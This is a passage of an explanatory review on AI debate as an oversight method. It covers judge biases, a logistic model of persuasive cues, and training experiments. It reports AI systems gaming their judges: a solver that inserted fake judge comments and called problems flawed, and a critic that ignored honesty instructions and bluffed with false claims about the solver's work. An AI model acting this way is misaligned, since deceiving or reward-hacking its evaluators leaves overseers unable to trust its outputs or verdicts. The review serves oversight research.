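Reading a debate helped few of the individual AI judges. Among those with no planted belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72 to 48 percent. The stronger models already answered most questions correctly without a debate, so reading one could fix few errors and could introduce new ones. Gemma had more room to improve but apparently couldn't identify the correct debater.

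### How the conditions compare

| Condition | Effect on judging | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for correct verdicts | May help if effort can reveal the flaw | Weak for debate; mostly from other tasks |
| Accountability, announced in advance, to an audience of unknown views | More careful thinking, but also more attention to irrelevant details | Moderate, but not tested in debates |
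| Freedom from distraction | More weight on content | Fairly strong |
| More time and rereading | Probably more weight on content | Indirect |
| Language and numbers that judges understand | Less reliance on the source, fewer statistical errors | Moderate |
| Training in research methods | Probably better detection of flaws | Limited; few studies of short training |
| Notebooks and checklists | Better understanding | One mock trial |
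| Warnings to ignore something | Often little or none | Moderate, but mostly about inadmissible evidence |
| Close or ambiguous evidence | Irrelevant factors decide more verdicts | Moderate; correlations from real trials |
| Discussion among people | Helped mock juries tell experts apart, but did not help debate judges | One experiment of each kind |
| Independent votes | More accurate if most judges are right, less accurate if most are wrong | Clear in theory; one test with 72 groups |
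| Discussion among copies of one AI model | Correct minorities give way more often than wrong ones | One experiment |

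## What happens when debaters are trained to win verdicts

A judge who follows the arguments may still give a little weight to jargon or a firm tone. This may do little harm in a single debate, but it can do much more in the scheme that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed, where the verdict also trains the debaters. After each debate, training makes whatever the winner did more likely in future. If firmer wording wins slightly more often, the debaters' wording will become firmer for as long as that helps them win, even if nobody intends to mislead the judge.

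### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration, with numbers chosen for convenience. Let *q* be the quality gap, or how much better the honest side's reasons seem to the judge, and let *c* be the cue gap, or how much more the honest side benefits from peripheral cues. If the dishonest side leads on cues, *c* is negative. The weights *a* and *b* are how strongly the judge responds to each gap. Then

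probability that the honest side wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(*aq* + *bc*)).

Suppose *a* is 1, *b* is 0.5 and the quality gap is 1.

| Cues | *aq* + *bc* | Honest side wins |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 73% |
| Dishonest side leads by 1 unit | 0.5 | 62% |
| Dishonest side leads by 2 units | 0 | 50% |
| Dishonest side leads by 3 units | −0.5 | 38% |
| Both sides add 3 units | 1 | 73% |

A lead of one unit does only modest harm. For comparison, the average effect of the tactics in Liu and colleagues' detective debates would be about three-quarters of a unit here. But training selects for larger leads. Suppose a debater writes 16 drafts whose use of cues is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one unit. The draft with the most cues will be about 1.8 units above average. If the honest side's speech were average, this would cut its chance of winning to about 53 percent. Reinforcement learning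 can go further than picking the best draft, because each round builds on what won in the last one.

In the optimistic case, shown in the last row of the table, both debaters learn the same tricks, so the tricks cancel out and the debater with the better reasons wins as often as before.

The model simplifies debate in several ways. It treats cues and reasons as separate, but a cue can change how a judge reads an ambiguous argument. It keeps *b* fixed, but an opponent who exposes a trick may make that trick useless or even harmful to the debater who used it. It also keeps the quality gap fixed, but training may improve the honest side's reasons.

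Most importantly, it omits cues that only a false position can use. A debater who doesn't have to respect the evidence can tell a tidier story than the true one, supply exact details that nobody recorded, or choose whichever false answer best fits what the judge already believes. An honest opponent can't do any of this. If such an advantage is worth two units, the honest side will win only half its debates even when it matches every other cue. The honest side may have its own advantages, such as being able to invite the judge to check anything, so only experiments can show which side gains more from training.

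### Training against a judge without an opponent

In reinforcement learning, a system produces many answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. *Reward hacking* occurs when the scores rise because the system has learned to exploit errors in the scoring. If the score is a judge's opinion, a wrong answer that convinces the judge scores as high as a correct one.

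According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can encourage convincing but factually flawed answers. Zhou (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* about models that learn from their own verdicts. Such training assumes that a model's verdict on an answer depends on whether the answer is correct, and Zhou found that this assumption fails.

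Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind could watch the process in detail because they used competition mathematics problems with known answers. A model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family wrote solutions, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was right. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The researchers never gave either model the correct answers, and they never updated the judge.

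The solver's accuracy at first rose with its reward, then fell while the reward kept rising. The solver had learned to write in an authoritative tone, skip steps, call problems flawed and insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. About 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30 percent complete.

The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge never changed, so the solver's answers must have caused this. In terms of the elaboration likelihood model (ELM), training seems to have produced messages that the judge scrutinized less. An AI judge's written assessment may not reflect everything that influenced its verdict, but this judge's verdicts also became less closely related to the truth.

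Tricks like these may be easier to learn than mathematics. The solver's gains on its training problems carried over to new problems better when the reward came from the judge than when it depended on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge makes the same exploitable errors on many problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. Cues should carry over between debates in the same way. The watermark argument helps only in a dispute about that letter, but a debater can use a confident tone in every debate, so training will reward the tone far more often.

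Training on what persuades people doesn't always make a model much more persuasive, however. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested a small open-weight model on 835 Americans, who read texts about ten political issues. They first trained the model on conspiracy texts, which stopped it from refusing to write persuasively. Training it on examples of persuasive arguments then increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on pairs of arguments, where one had changed readers' minds more than the other, added only 0.03. But in that stage the model learned from a fixed set of arguments, and a system that keeps trying new arguments on a judge has more chances to find what works.

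### Training debaters against each other

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first success at training debaters in this way. An attempt the year before produced no significant gain in the judge's accuracy. Both projects used questions about stories and assigned one debater the wrong answer, so they tested whether training debaters helps a judge choose between two given answers. Developers ultimately want a model's own answers to become more accurate, which neither project tested.

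Kenton and colleagues tested the latter by adding a critic to their mathematics experiment. The same model played both solver and critic. After the solver wrote a solution, the critic wrote a short critique, and the judge read both before voting eight times. If six of the eight votes accepted the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
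|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between learning from the judge and learning from the correct answers, but the gain was only two percentage points. The paper reports a 99.9 percent probability that debate is better. The researchers acknowledge that this figure is too high because their calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

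The more important benefit is that accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic but fell without one. Developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't stop training then.

The researchers tracked the judge's performance by measuring the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to correctness. Simple accuracy would have been misleading, because once three-quarters of the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts every solution is right 75 percent of the time. The correlation fell steadily without a critic but took much longer to decline with one.

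The opponent had to do more than offer an alternative solution. When Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions side by side and asked which was better, reward hacking set in faster than with a single solution. Two solutions give the judge more to compare, including their tone, but neither includes criticism of the other.

It is less clear whether the critic needs training too. In preliminary tests, critics that did not learn during training were no better than having no critic. But the paper cites an experiment in which adding a critic improved accuracy, while optimizing the critic added little. That experiment optimized only by selecting the best of several responses, which may be too weak a substitute for training.

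### What the critic learned

The critic gained whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. Its instructions were to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did so, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. It pointed out steps the solver had really skipped, and also quibbled about the wording of problems. A critic with more combative instructions ended up behaving the same way.

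Training also overrode instructions to give wrong answers. The solver learned to ignore them and solve the problems, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as before. In both cases the reward mattered more than the instructions, so asking debaters to be honest gives little protection if dishonesty wins debates.

Without a word limit, the critic eventually won almost every debate by writing more and more. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but also left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach debaters to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

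They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic responded mainly by bluffing, with emphatic formatting and false claims about what the solver had written, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge's verdicts more reliable and brought its accuracy close to what the stronger judge had achieved without a reply. The solver's replies also became more emphatic and accusatory, so neither debater behaved desirably, but the judge went back to examining the mathematics. This resembles the case in the logistic model where both sides add cues and the side with better reasons still wins.

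Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment from the same year in which the solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections as training went on. They suspect that the problems were too easy. The solver could already do most of them, and the researchers had to limit its reasoning to leave room for improvement.

It may seem odd that a solver can improve while the judge gets worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 percent of solutions are correct and that an aggressive critic gets the judge to reject 60 percent of the correct ones and 90 percent of the incorrect ones. The judge's verdict accuracy is

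0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50,

which is no better than tossing a coin. Yet a correct solution still wins 40 percent of the time and an incorrect one only 10 percent, so the solver has a strong incentive to be correct. A developer who wants only better solutions could live with this for a while. Someone who relies on the verdicts themselves, for example to decide whether a system is safe, could not.

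Another test is relevant to the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The researchers gave a critic the answer key and trained it on solutions from a model that did not change. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Having the correct answers was evidently not enough to convince this judge, perhaps because arguments rarely changed its verdicts or because those verdicts were too erratic to learn from.

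All of these results come from mathematics, where a solution has a definite answer and a critic can point to a particular line. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, trained agents on reasoning about long texts, using a version of debate in which an estimator evaluates competing provers' claims. They report that the incentives failed even though they had matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions. Questions about politics or research strategy would probably be harder still, because the judge has fewer settled facts against which to check either side.

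### Errors that a debater can find

Irving worries that trained debaters will steer toward the few questions the judge gets wrong, which make up at most a fraction *ε* of some distribution *μ*. A judge with a good record may therefore still be a poor source of training rewards. Suppose she is wrong on 1 percent of questions, and a debater can choose which of 100 questions will decide the debate. If her errors are independent, there is a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that she is wrong about at least one of them. A debater trained on her verdicts may well have learned which kinds of questions she gets wrong.

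*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes the same prediction about safety research done by AI systems. Optimization will concentrate the systems' mistakes among the kinds that human reviewers are least likely to catch, so a review that finds few errors may be weaker evidence of sound research than it seems.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving proposes a rule to deal with this. One debater, Alice, defends a claim and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob may choose a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction *ε* of *μ*, and whenever one of them comes up in the debate, he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any replacements Bob is allowed to make. An argument that depends on a single judgment will fail, but one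 that reaches its conclusion by several independent routes may succeed.

Bob's set would be far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy whether each question belongs to the set. Testing the copy on random questions from *μ* would show whether it says yes too often. But the copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving does not yet have a solution to this problem.

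Choosing *μ* is an even harder problem. A limit on the judge's errors that holds for everyday questions may not hold for the questions trained debaters ask. If *μ* covers the debaters' questions instead, developers can observe it, but they have no particular reason to think the judge is rarely wrong about those questions.

A commenter on Irving's post raised a further objection, which also applies to the letter dated 1791. Questions about eighteenth-century watermarks are a tiny fraction of all the questions people ask, so Bob could claim every one of them, and Alice could no longer use the watermark. A rule strict enough to stop a dishonest debater might also stop an honest one from proving anything about a narrow subject.

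### Juries with different weaknesses

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call the exploitation of a judge's errors *judge hacking*. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris et al. show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and argue that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. To illustrate with the logistic model, suppose three judges vote independently, and each supports the honest side 73 percent of the time when cues are equal. If the dishonest side then finds a trick worth three units, a susceptible judge supports the honest side only 38 percent of the time.

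| Judges susceptible to the trick | Majority supports the honest side |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| One | 68% |
| Two | 49% |
| All three | 32% |

A three-member jury protects well against a trick that works on only one member, but it does worse than a single judge against a trick that works on all three. Training a debater on the jury's verdict would also reward it for finding tricks that work on most members, so a jury that looks diverse before training may turn out to share weaknesses.

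AI judges seem to have a lot in common already. The title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) sums up its finding that correlated errors greatly reduce the value of a panel. A standard formula for the effective number of votes is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. By this formula, nine judges are worth two independent ones if *ρ* is about 0.44. *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small language models as judges, found that the best ones shared most of their mistakes. The best jury of three was right 89.61 percent of the time, compared with 89.55 percent for the best single judge.

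Experiments by Carro and colleagues give some support for diverse panels of AI judges, since discussion helped only mixed panels. But the experiments did not test voting by mixed panels, and the debaters had not been trained to beat the panel. The researchers note that their results therefore concern average performance, whereas the danger comes from the worst case a debater can find.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has asked whether training would work better if it gave more weight to confident human judgments. This might remove some noise, but it could also make training worse, because a persuasive trick may make a judge both wrong and more confident, and training would then give that error more weight.

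### AI judges compared with people

Like people, AI judges can be swayed by surface features such as an authoritative tone, emphatic language and the order in which they read two answers. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), AI advocates argued hard legal questions from real cases before AI judges. Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”* reports that the stronger advocate won between 58 and 71 percent of cases on average across 20 models, and 90 percent in the most extreme contests.

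These figures don't show that the judges were responding to style, because a stronger advocate may also find better legal arguments, and a court is supposed to be open to those. The researchers found strong evidence that legal content played some role, but could not determine how much of the effect came from content rather than rhetorical form.

How well people resist rhetoric also seems to depend on what they look for. Among the human judges in Liu and colleagues' altered debates, 119 of 188 (63 percent) sided with the debater who used a tactic, but only 2 of the 8 who based their verdict on inconsistencies did. In a separate analysis of written explanations, 9 of the 19 judges who mentioned a flaw in the reasoning sided with that debater, compared with 104 of the 162 who mentioned neither a flaw nor a bias. The groups of 8 and 19 are too small to establish much, though both were less likely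 to side with the debater who used a tactic. Looking for contradictions may help more than looking for bias, since 8 of the 13 judges who mentioned a bias still voted for the side that had one.

AI judges also have weaknesses that people probably lack. A human judge who reads a comment saying that the judge is convinced knows that she didn't write it, but the AI judge in the mathematics experiment kept rewarding solutions with such comments. AI judges have advantages too. They can check a long calculation without getting bored, and they may already know the answer, as the stronger models in Carro and colleagues' study often did. But a bad adviser can persuade a judge to abandon an answer it knows. Questioning a single adviser lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84 to 77 percent but hardly changed the accuracy of people, who knew much less to begin with.

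For training, the average size of these biases may matter less than how easily a debater can learn to exploit them. An AI judge that developers never update will respond to the same trick in the same way thousands of times, so training can consistently reinforce it. Human judges differ from one another and may become suspicious of a trick after seeing it repeatedly. They are also too slow and expensive to judge every training debate, so developers will often train an AI model to imitate them. Debaters would then learn to exploit that model's own errors as well as any it had picked up from people. Developers could check for this by having people judge a sample of debates from each stage of training. If the human and AI judges agree less as training goes on, the debaters have probably found something that works on only one of them. Continued agreement wouldn't rule out a trick that works on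 both.
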